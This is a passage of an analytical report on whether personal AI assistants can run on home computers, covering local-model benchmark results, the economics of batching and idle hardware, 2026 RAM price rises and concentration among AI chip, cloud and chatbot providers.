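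Developers keep looking for ways around the RAM limit. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that the Colibrì project had run a 1.5 TB model with 25 GB of RAM. Nearly all the parameters had to stay in storage, and the model ran slowly. In November, Edge0 (2026) released an open model with 145 billion parameters that runs on a compatible laptop, uses at most 29 GB of RAM and writes more than 80 tokens a second. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 72.5 GB, so Edge0 must be using fewer than 2 bits per parameter or keeping some parameters out of RAM. The model fits on a 32 GB laptop but not on a typical 16 GB one.

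### Searching one's own files

An ordinary laptop already handles one of an assistant's most common jobs, finding things in the user's files. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on a 16 GB Apple laptop with collections of 1,000 to 1 million passages. A small model turns each passage and the user's question into separate lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning. The software then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

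The laptop's search results scored 0.990 with 1,000 passages, 0.910 with 100,000 and 0.736 with a million, on a scale where 1 means that the right passages came first. Keyword search scored 0.592 at 100,000. Each search took a few hundredths of a second at most. Preparing the collection took 3 minutes for 100,000 passages and 48 minutes for a million. A cheaper laptop with no graphics card ranked the passages equally well but took 18 minutes to prepare 100,000.

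Office workers typically keep 30,000 to 190,000 files, according to research that Zerhoudi's team cites. This suggests that a laptop can handle most people's collections, but the passages in this test were short extracts from web pages. Software would have to cut a long contract into dozens of passages, so someone with 100,000 files could easily have more than a million passages.

Once the passage is found, a model has to write the answer. The right answer appeared in 56% of replies from the local 7-billion-parameter model and 60% of replies from GPT-4o mini, the cloud model, so neither did very well. Only 147 of the test questions had a known answer, so the four-point gap is about six answers, too few to say that the cloud model was better. The local model took 4.0 seconds per answer, compared with 0.9 for the cloud model.

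### A million questions, one at a time

Much of what people ask an assistant has nothing to do with their files. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on just over a million queries, using eight kinds of chip. Half a million queries were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, another half a million were reasoning questions, mostly in science and computing, and the remaining 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams. Each query was a single message with a single reply.

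The researchers checked the reasoning and exam answers against reference answers. Most chat prompts have no single right answer, so another model judged whether the local reply was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters at a time. This definition includes GPT-OSS-120B, which is too large to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory.

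Their best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the queries. This counts a query as handled if any of the local models got it right, which assumes that each query goes to the model that would answer it best. Nobody can sort queries that well in advance. Using so many models also raises the figure through lucky guesses. One of the exams offers ten options per question, so at least one of 20 models guessing independently would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Luck matters less than this example suggests, because real models do much better than guessing and few of the queries came from the exams. Still, 88.7% is an upper limit that no actual assistant would reach.

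The paper's appendix implies a lower ceiling. At least one local model there solved 98.4% of the chat prompts and 63.0% of the reasoning questions, an average of 80.7%. The main text gives 88.3% for the same reasoning questions. The appendix may cover fewer models, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The share of queries that each year's best single local model answered correctly rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025, but the machines also got bigger. The 2023 figure is for Mixtral-8x7B on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Llama-3.1-8B reached 48.7% in 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 71.3% in 2025 on a Mac with 128 GB. Someone who kept the same laptop therefore saw a smaller improvement. Comparing models of equal size gives a better estimate of that improvement. Qwen3-8B scored 57.5% in 2025, about nine points more than Llama-3.1-8B the year before. GPT-OSS-20B, which needs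 about 10 GB at 4-bit precision and so just fits on a 16 GB laptop, averaged 66.7%.

The best cloud model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 80.3%. Almost none of its lead came from chat, where it scored 89.5% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.2%. On the reasoning questions, GPT-5 scored 82.9% and the best local model scored 67.3%.

Results also varied by subject. The table gives the share of queries that at least one local model solved, from the appendix.

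| Subject | Chat prompts | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 99.5% | 67.3% |
| Arts, entertainment and media | 98.7% | 52.9% |
| Education | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Law | 98.6% | 69.0% |
| Medicine | 98.1% | 66.3% |
| Business and finance | 97.8% | 55.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 98.9% | 40.8% |
| Office and administrative work | 91.6% | 48.0% (25 questions) |

Office and administrative work, the subject closest to what a personal assistant does, had the lowest score of any subject in chat. It made up only 1.4% of the chat prompts, while arts and entertainment made up 47%. The study is good evidence that a home computer can help someone write a wedding speech, but weaker evidence that it can help with administrative tasks such as rebooking a caterer.

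#### Energy and sorting

The study's title refers to accuracy divided by power. On that measure, local models and chips together improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips 1.7. Data-centre chips are still more efficient. Running the same model with one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. It delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule, a measure that also accounts for how long the chip runs, while a SambaNova chip delivered 6.5 to 7.4 times as much. Data centres can widen the gap further by batching, which means processing many users' requests together.

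A data centre uses less energy than a home device to run the same model, but a small model at home can use less than a large one in a data centre. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured 27 milliwatt-hours per question on their laptop and put the cloud's total at around 400, but the cloud figure comes from other researchers' estimates for far larger models.

This is why sending easy queries to small models saves so much energy and money. Saad-Falcon's team simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, in which four small models on Macs answered what they could and Qwen3-235B in a data centre answered the rest. With perfect sorting, energy use fell by 80.4% and cost by 73.8%, compared with sending everything to the large model. With sorting that was right 80% of the time, the savings were 64.3% and 59.0%. The simulation assumes that wrongly sorted queries end up with the large model, so answer quality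 doesn't fall. A real assistant would have to detect that its small model had made a mistake. Even with perfect sorting, about a fifth of the queries would leave the user's home.

### OpenJarvis

Carrying out a task is harder for an assistant than answering a question, because it must choose tools, use them in the right order and notice when something has gone wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built OpenJarvis to see how much of this a local model could do.

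The first experiment changed only the model in OpenClaw and a similar assistant, Hermes Agent, replacing the usual cloud model, Claude Opus 4.6, with Qwen3.5-9B. OpenClaw's score fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on PinchBench, a set of 23 tasks such as handling email and managing a calendar. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning, it fell from 58.0% to 19.2%. Hermes Agent lost 25 points on PinchBench and 33 on GAIA.

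Much of this loss came from the software around the model. Its developers had written the instructions and the descriptions of tools with a large cloud model in mind, and a small model needs different ones. OpenJarvis divides an assistant into five parts that developers can change separately:

- the model;
- the program that runs the model;
- the agent, meaning its instructions and its cycle of acting and checking;
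- the tools and stored memory;
- a learning component that adjusts the other parts.

Adjusting the software to suit the same 9-billion-parameter model raised its score to about 88% on PinchBench, recovering 77% of the loss, and to about 41% on GAIA, recovering 57%. The researchers think the rest of the GAIA gap remains because the model is too small for the amount of reasoning GAIA requires.

They then compared 11 local models with three cloud models on eight benchmarks containing 508 tasks. The table shows the cloud model with the highest average score, the best local model, and a smaller local model closer to what a laptop can run. The last column gives the smaller model's scores after a cloud model had tuned it.

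| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCall-15 (choosing tools) | 53.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.5% |
| PinchBench (email, calendar, research) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 93.9% | 78.6% | 48.5% | 83.0% |
| τ-Bench V2 (customer service) | 89.5% | 91.6% | 77.1% | 91.8% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (technical support) | 89.4% | 86.2% | 75.3% | 90.5% |
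| GAIA (general assistance) | 62.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepResearchBench (research reports) | 90.1% | 80.5% | 75.8% | 92.5% |
| LiveResearchBench (web research) | 90.0% | 90.5% | 77.5% | 91.0% |
| Average | 83.5% | 80.3% | 67.4% | 82.3% |

The paper emphasises that local models came within 3.2 points of the cloud, but that figure is for Qwen3.5-122B, which at 8 bits per parameter nearly fills a 128 GB machine. Qwen3.5-9B was 16.1 points behind even at 16 bits, where it needs 18 GB. A typical laptop would have to run it at 4 bits, which would probably lower its score by a few more points.

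Some of the ties mean little. ToolCall-15 has only 15 scenarios, so the 6.7-point difference between Qwen3.5-122B and Opus equals one scenario. The researchers acknowledge that PinchBench is so easy for these models that several score 100%. They also warn that five runs per model are too few to establish differences of less than 5 points, which includes the 3.2-point difference. They report that local models cost about 800 times less per query, but this counts only fees to outside services, not the machine or electricity.

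#### Tuning by a cloud model

The tuning takes place before anyone uses the assistant. A cloud model reads records of tasks the local system has attempted and groups the failures by cause. One group might be questions about someone's schedule that the local model answered without opening the calendar. The cloud model then proposes changes, such as a clearer description of the calendar tool, new instructions or further training of the local model. OpenJarvis tries each change on separate test tasks and keeps it only if results improve for the group of failures it targets and fall by no more than one point for any other group. After tuning, the assistant runs without the cloud model.

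Tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's average from 67.4% to 82.3%, close to Opus 4.6's score. Smaller models also improved, but Qwen3.5-4B reached only 57.6%. These gains are the best evidence against the first premise, because they suggest that much of a small model's shortfall comes from a lack of good preparation.

The result is less general than it looks. The researchers tuned the model separately for each benchmark, and each figure in the last column is the best of three attempts with different cloud models. The average therefore covers eight versions of the model, whereas a user needs one assistant that can handle both a phone bill and a school form. Nobody has shown that a system tuned this way does equally well on tasks unlike those it was tuned for.

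Tuning doesn't have to expose the user's data, because the records can come from public benchmarks or invented tasks. If users want the assistant to learn from their own errands, OpenJarvis removes names, passwords and similar details before sending approved records to the cloud model. By default, it also leaves out records from sources the user has marked as sensitive. A user can have a larger local model do the tuning instead, but the researchers did not test how well that works. One round of tuning cost about $16 in fees.

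### Browsing, coding and long tasks

Saad-Falcon and Narayan, who develop OpenJarvis, wrote in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (May 2026) that local models now do nearly as well as they can at chat and simple retrieval, but that cloud models still lead in coding and in tasks that use a browser.

Browsing matters most for a personal assistant, since many dentists and restaurants take bookings only through a website. None of the eight benchmarks mainly tests clicking through a live site to book or buy something. Even the tuned 9-billion-parameter model stayed 15 points behind on GAIA, which at least requires searching the web.

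A smaller test in *Intelligence per Watt* helps separate the effect of the machine from that of the model. It ran the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 on 165 GAIA questions, once as a compressed copy on a 128 GB Mac and once on a server with eight data-centre chips. The model got 14.2% right on the Mac, about two points below its 16.4% on the server, and took 52 seconds per question instead of 5. These scores are far below those in the OpenJarvis tests, which used newer models and different software.

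Coding results vary with the type of task. Gemma4-26B, an open-weight model from Google that would fit on a 32 GB laptop at 4 bits, scored 99.1% on LiveCodeBench, higher than any of the cloud models. But the benchmark consists of short, self-contained puzzles from early 2025, about a year before Gemma 4 came out, so some may have been in its training data. On 80 longer command-line tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 37.5% on the Mac.

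Small differences in accuracy between models matter more on long tasks. Suppose an errand takes 20 steps and the assistant cannot recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of such errands, while one that gets each step right 96% of the time will finish 44%. Few people would notice that three-point difference in conversation. Assistants do catch some of their own mistakes, so the real gap in finished errands should be smaller, but the way errors compound helps explain how a local model can match a cloud model in chat and still fail at booking a holiday.

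### Downloadable and runnable

Reports that open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones are usually about models that nobody could run at home. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, since developers can train their models to do well on tests that anyone can download.

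Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro updates, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 1.4 TB of RAM, as much as eleven 128 GB machines have together. Dell's largest AI desktop workstation, with 748 GB, could hold only about half the model. A household therefore cannot run such a model, but a company or university can run it on its own servers, which matters a good deal for competition among hosts.

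Model names add to the confusion because one name can cover very different sizes. Ackerman writes that models "like Qwen 3.8" are getting close to the best cloud models on everyday tasks, from coding to calendar management. The largest Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters. Hobbyists run Qwen3.8-27B, according to GPU Partner's *A beginner's guide to Local AI with Inkling, Qwen, and Unsloth*. That version needs 13.5 GB at 4 bits, which is comfortable on a 24 GB machine and very tight on a 16 GB one.

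For models small enough to run at home, Saad-Falcon and Narayan estimate the lag at 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks. If the lag holds, a model on a home computer with enough RAM could match GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots started with, on most of these tasks sometime between March and September 2027. OpenAI will presumably be using a better model by then.

### Does the bar rise?

The lag matters less if "good enough" is a fixed standard, as it appears to be for many errands. Moving a dentist appointment will be no harder in 2028 than it is now, so once a home model can do it reliably, a more capable cloud model adds little. OpenAI's decision to give some of Dots' tasks to lighter models follows much the same reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, notes that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a given task. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)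 predicts that open models will spread mainly through repetitive work, and much personal administration is repetitive.

Past releases give more support to the view that open models will keep trailing the best closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o that December, and closed companies again moved ahead. Users' expectations rose too, since few people in 2024 expected a chatbot to spend an afternoon comparing insurance policies and then buy one. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Closed companies may also have an advantage because they can train their models on how their users respond.

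Some errands get harder when the other side also gets a better model. If an airline uses a strong model to handle refund claims, a passenger with a weaker one may get less money, even if the passenger's model would have seemed good a year earlier. The same goes for haggling over a used car or spotting a well-written scam. A six-month lag could leave the user worse off every time in these cases, though it doesn't matter for renewing a library book.

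People who argue that an assistant "as useful as Dots or Muse" is impossible without the big companies are using a standard that rises as Dots and Muse improve. A device assistant will fall short of that standard as long as it lags at all. Someone who mainly wants help with email, appointments and old documents could reasonably use a fixed standard. A 128 GB machine probably already meets that standard for work outside the browser, and a 16 GB laptop meets it for finding documents and answering everyday questions.

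## Why data centres run the same model more cheaply

The second premise is that data centres run any given model more cheaply than a home device can. This is true by a wide margin for anyone who would have to buy a machine for the purpose, mainly because a personal machine sits idle nearly all day. It is usually false for people who already own a suitable computer.

### Reading the whole model for every token

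A chip has too little storage of its own to keep a model's parameters, so it reads them from RAM again for every token. This sets a limit on speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ RAM bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters used per token

A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 7 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each token. Saad-Falcon and Narayan put the bandwidth of Apple's better chips at around 500 GB a second, so one user gets at most 500 ÷ 7, or about 71 tokens a second. An ordinary desktop processor moves only about 50 GB a second, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which limits it to about seven tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not help much, because the processor can already do about 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a 4-bit model needs only four operations per byte.

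Measurements fit the formula fairly well. Apple found that a laptop with its M5 chip, which reads RAM 28% faster than the M4, generated tokens 19% to 27% faster than an M4 laptop.

The formula gives a maximum speed, and some chips run well below it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia data-centre chips, with one user at a time. In the main test, the slowest chip, the L4, reached 81% of its theoretical speed, while the fastest, the H100, reached only 27%, partly because it finishes each small operation so quickly that it has to wait for the computer to start the next one. A single user would therefore leave most of an expensive chip's capacity unused.

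Speed also depends on the software. Storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut the time per token by about 75%, but on the L4, Chen found that one common program cut it by 5%, another by 27% and a third by 72%.

Generation slows sharply if the model does not fit in RAM. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on small devices, adds a second term to the formula for parameters that must be read from storage on every pass. Suppose 2 GB of the model's 7 GB is on a drive that reads 5 GB a second. Each token then takes an extra 0.4 seconds, and the speed falls from 71 tokens a second to between two and three.

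Speculative decoding is one good way around the rule of one read per token. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that the large model typically accepts 70% to 90% of the predictions. By his formula, speculative decoding would make the home machine about twice as fast if the small model were a tenth the size of the large one and predicted four tokens at a time, with 80% accepted. Data centres also use speculative decoding, so it does little to close the gap.

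### Many users, one read

A data centre can also spread each read over many people by batching. Once the chip has read a parameter, it can use it for 64 users' tokens as easily as for one. Saad-Falcon and Narayan give the bandwidth of current server chips as 4.8 to 8 TB a second. At 8 TB a second, a chip can read the 7 GB model about 1,143 times a second. If each pass generates one token for each of 64 users, the chip can produce up to about 73,000 tokens a second. That is up to about a thousand times the home machine's output, with only 16 times its bandwidth.

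No real server would reach that figure, because computation and stored context both get in the way.

Computation matters because reading is shared and arithmetic is not. Every extra user adds about two operations per parameter. Erdil expresses the time for one pass as the larger of two quantities:

- reading time = size of the parameters ÷ bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × number of parameters × users ÷ operations per second

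Dividing the result by the number of users gives the chip time each token takes. While reading takes longer than arithmetic, adding a user causes no delay and reduces the chip time per token. Once arithmetic takes longer, extra users slow the server down without reducing the chip time per token any further. For the desktop processor described above, the two times are equal at five users. In Erdil's model of H100 servers, efficient batches range from 58 to 247 users, depending on the language model.

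Stored context is the set of intermediate results a model keeps for every token of a conversation or document it has read. Each user has their own, so the chip must read each one separately, and batching does not reduce this reading, as *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) explains. With long documents, stored context can take up more memory than the model itself, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

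This matters for assistants, which spend much of their time reading mail and web pages. Suppose each of the 64 users has a context of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words), and each token takes up 128 KB, Chen's figure for one 7-billion-parameter model. The server then reads 84 GB of context on every pass as well as the 7 GB model, and its output falls from 73,000 tokens a second to about 5,600. The home machine reads only one context and slows from 71 tokens a second to 60. The server still produces more than 90 times as much as the home machine, so it is cheaper per token at capacity unless it costs more than 90 times as much.

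Longer contexts shrink data centres' cost advantage further. Erdil calculates the effect for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens, each user's context takes up 36 GB of memory, and reading it costs about $6 for every million tokens generated, however many people share the server. Newer designs use less memory for context, with DeepSeek-V3 needing about a sixth as much per token.

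Batching greatly reduces the cost of short conversations. Erdil estimates that running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 16 bits costs 52 cents per million tokens, with 127 users per batch and chips that rent for $2 an hour. With only one user and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives a cost of at least $24 per million tokens.

### The price of an idle machine

Batching explains how a host can afford its chips, but the larger problem for a home machine is that its owner rarely uses it. At 71 tokens a second, an assistant that writes 30,000 tokens a day keeps the machine busy for only about seven minutes a day.

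The home figures in the table rest on these assumptions:

- the machine costs $2,000, lasts four years and has no resale value;
- it reads RAM at 500 GB a second and writes at the full 71 tokens a second;
- it draws 50 watts while writing and nothing in between;
- electricity costs 17 cents per kWh.

The hosted prices come from two lists. OpenRouter's *Qwen3 14B* page shows what hosting companies charged in late November 2026 for a model the same size as the one in the example. The other list, which the hosting company Doubleword published in August, gives its prices for customers who can wait for answers.

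| Option | Tokens written per day | Cost per million written |
|---|---|---|
| Home machine bought for the assistant | 30,000 | $46 |
| Home machine bought for the assistant | 1 million | $1.40 |
| Home machine bought for the assistant, writing day and night | 6.2 million | 25 cents |
| Home machine bought for other reasons | Any | 3 cents |
| Hosted Qwen3 14B | Any | 22 cents, plus 10 cents per million read |
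| Hosted Qwen3.5-9B, delayed answers | Any | 8 cents, plus 5 cents per million read |
| Hosted GPT-OSS-20B, delayed answers | Any | 7 cents, plus 2 cents per million read |

A home machine running constantly would cost about as much per token as the hosted Qwen3 14B, so at the prices people actually pay, idle time accounts for nearly all of the cost difference. Users would not notice a difference in speed, since the cheapest standard host on OpenRouter generates about 70 tokens a second.

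Assistants read more than they write, and hosts charge for both. Saad-Falcon's team timed home machines on a long request in which the model read eight times as much as it wrote. At that ratio, someone whose assistant writes 30,000 tokens a day would pay a host about $45 over four years, compared with $2,000 for the machine.

The result reverses for someone who already owns a suitable computer. Reading and writing the same amount would use less than $5 of electricity over four years, if the computer reads at the speed Apple reports for a 14-billion-parameter model on an M5 laptop. Home chips use more energy than data-centre chips for the same work, but the amounts are too small to matter much. Keeping the computer on overnight to watch for messages can use more electricity than the work itself. If it draws an assumed 5 watts while idle, that adds about $30 over the four years and shrinks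 its advantage over the host from about $40 to about $10. At 10 watts, it would cost more than the host.

Qwen3 14B dates from April 2025 and is a weak agent by current standards. It solves 34.5% of the technical-support tasks in τ²-Bench Telecom. The newer and smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.3% on the same benchmark in the OpenJarvis tests. Doubleword charges less for Qwen3.5-9B than for Qwen3 14B, so the comparison does not overstate the hosts' price advantage.

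### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculations so far are for models that use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, use only some of them. Most of their parameters sit in blocks called experts, and a small component selects a few experts for each token.

For one user, this design uses more RAM to gain speed. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits it reads about 1.5 GB per token, so an M5 laptop could write up to about 100 tokens a second, compared with 22 for the 14-billion-parameter model. But it used 17.3 GB of RAM in Apple's measurements, compared with 9.2 GB for the smaller model. The owner has to buy enough RAM to hold all the parameters, even though nine-tenths of them are idle at any given moment.

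On a server, different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch keeps all the experts busy and spreads the cost of the RAM across its users. If each token uses a tenth of the experts, a batch of 64 gives each expert only six or seven tokens, so the host needs about 640 users to share each memory read as widely as an ordinary model does with 64. The most efficient arrangement Erdil finds for DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture of experts, spreads it over 54 chips, which requires the traffic of a popular service rather than a household.

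Saad-Falcon and Narayan conclude that models for home use should avoid the mixture-of-experts design, and should instead have fewer parameters and use all of them. Their argument is only partly convincing. They describe home machines as having plenty of RAM, 128 GB or more, but too little bandwidth. A mixture of experts uses a lot of RAM and little bandwidth, so it seems to suit such a machine quite well, even if a server makes better use of it. Their objection is much stronger for a laptop with 16 GB, and it has become stronger for everyone as RAM has become expensive.

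### RAM prices in 2026

An 8-gigabit (1 GB) DDR4 memory chip cost $25 in August, 4.4 times as much as a year earlier, according to Edaily's *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배* (2026). In October the price rose for the nineteenth month in a row, to $27.50 (Rojas, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, 2026). At that price, the chips for 16 GB of RAM cost about $440, up from about $90 in August 2025. DDR5, the newer type, set a price record for the tenth month in a row in October, and Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) reports that some buyers have begun to cut their orders.

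Retail customers have seen similar price rises. Morales (2026) reports in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* that the German laptop maker Schenker said in September that DDR5 laptop modules cost six times as much as a year earlier, and that it raised its own prices.

Demand from AI data centres has driven up RAM prices. Their chips need a special stacked kind of RAM, and Rojas cites a Micron executive who says each gigabyte of it uses about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary RAM. The three companies that make nearly all advanced RAM earn more from the stacked kind, so they have moved production to it. Worldwide RAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price was about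 four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

This changes the cost per token little. If the $2,000 machine went up to $2,500, its tokens would cost $57 per million instead of $46, and both figures are far above the hosted price. It does more harm to the one case in which a home device is cheaper, when someone already owns a good enough computer. Global PC shipments fell by 20% in a year (Hale, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, 2026), so people are keeping older machines. Manufacturers also still sell laptops with 8 GB of memory, which James advises against buying in *RAM prices are crazy high* (2026). The 14-billion-parameter model in Apple's test would not fit on one, and an 8-billion-parameter model needs 5.6 GB, which would leave very little for anything else.

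Forecasters expect DRAM prices to keep rising, but more slowly. TrendForce, a market research firm, predicts increases of 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and smaller ones through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly ranges for 2027 add up to a rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Industry sources say the leading manufacturers will supply 30% to 50% less over the next two to three quarters, according to Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) reports that Samsung's finance chief expects shortages to last through 2028.

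### Shortages, subsidies and sharing

Data centres have to buy RAM too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that RAM and flash storage will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by half. On those figures, their capital spending on everything else would fall by about 9% in 2027. Saad-Falcon and Narayan write that people's use of language models is growing faster than cloud capacity, and see this as a reason to move easy work to home devices. Their estimate that this would save 60% to 80% may be too high, because it assumes that the data centre handles only 16 requests at a time, well below the batches in Erdil's model.

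Shortages could push up hosted prices, and there are small signs of this. Reading a million tokens with Qwen3 14B cost 6 cents in June, according to LLM Reference's *Qwen3 14B on OpenRouter*, and 10 cents in November, although the price of writing a million fell from 24 cents to 22. For someone who generates 30,000 tokens a day, a $2,000 machine would save money only if hosted prices rose more than fortyfold.

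Investor subsidies are less likely to explain today's low prices for open-weight models than for subscriptions. Any company can rent chips and host Qwen, so a host that charged too little now would have little chance of outlasting its rivals and raising prices later. A company that sells its own closed model has more freedom to do this. When Erdil compared his cost model with 2024 market prices, hosts of open-weight models appeared to charge more than the rent on their chips but less than twice as much.

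Ackerman argues that expensive home hardware may start to make sense as subscription prices gradually rise, or as companies allow less use for the same money. Whether it does depends on the subscription. One of the new $6,000 laptops costs as much as 25 years of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, but only two and a half years of a $200-a-month plan. The subscriber also gets a better model than the laptop can run.

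Sharing a machine reduces its idle time. If 33 people each generate 30,000 tokens a day, the machine needs just under four hours to produce the total of about a million. Reading eight times as many tokens would add about five and a half hours at the M5's speed. Each person's share comes to about $64 over four years, including electricity, compared with $45 from a host. A club could therefore remove most of the price difference between owning a machine alone and using a host, and it could also batch requests that arrive together. A family of four would save less, paying about $500 each.

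Club members would have to wait at busy times, and whoever looked after the machine could read the other members' requests unless the software prevented it. Households can also combine computers they already own. Ackerman mentions PAIR, a new Nvidia technology that pools the computing power of several machines on one network.

Many people want a device assistant for reasons other than saving money. They want to keep their data at home, work without a connection, or know that nobody will replace the model they rely on. Someone who has to buy the $2,000 machine would pay about $41 a month more for these benefits than for a hosted copy of the same model. That extra cost is twice the price of ChatGPT Plus, and some lawyers and doctors would happily pay it, but most households would not. Someone whose laptop already has enough RAM gets the same benefits for almost nothing.

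Few of those laptop owners seem to know it. Pete Warden, who develops speech software that runs on people's own devices, blames marketing more than difficult setup. In *Why AI Wants to Be Local* (Lorica, 2026), he says local models are very hard to make money from, so companies prefer to promote services they can charge for monthly.

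## Why users and money gather on a few platforms

The third premise is that hosting is concentrated in a few firms. How consolidated the market looks depends on which part of it one examines. A handful of companies own most of the computers that run AI models, and one chatbot gets most of the use, but any company that can rent servers can run an open-weight model.

### Five layers

A layer of the market is consolidated if a few companies supply most of it and dissatisfied customers have few alternatives. Consolidation takes a different form at each layer.

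| Layer | Consolidated if | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few companies design most of the processors that run models | Nvidia, Google |
| Cloud | A few companies own most of the computers and rent them out | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Models | Few companies train models good enough for an assistant | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba |
| Assistants | Most people use one of a few products | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |
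| Operating systems | A few companies decide what other software on a phone may do | Google, Apple |

Google is the only company in all five rows. It holds around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rely mainly on Nvidia. Four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes that the biggest cloud companies pay less per chip than the average customer, so a small host probably pays more for its hardware.

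Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They use much of it themselves, so spending on rented computers is a better measure of the cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of that spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), which covers all business cloud services, not only AI. These three companies still compete with one another. Google's share rose by three points in a year while Amazon's fell by three, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

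Companies can compete in one layer of the technology industry while depending on a layer that has little competition. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That made it one of the ten largest cloud companies, with little more than 1% of the market. Its growth shows that newcomers can enter the cloud business, but it fills its data centres with Nvidia chips, so it does not make the chip market more competitive. Similarly, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compete for people who carry one of roughly 5 billion active iPhones and Android phones, a figure from BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026), but Apple and Google control the software on nearly all of those phones.

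### Who uses what

In the most recent figures, for September 2026, ChatGPT had more than 81% of all website and app sessions across six chatbots, and no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The figures exclude Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot.

Other measures show a much smaller lead. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports a user count by the research firm Sensor Tower. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) covers website visits, and Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports survey results.

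| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions, websites and apps | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Users, websites and apps | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Website visits | May 2026 | About 53% | 27–28% | Nearly 9% | Similarweb |
| US adults who ever use it | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |

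ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. These numbers match the user shares only if the total is about 2.4 billion, which suggests that Sensor Tower counts people once for each product they use.

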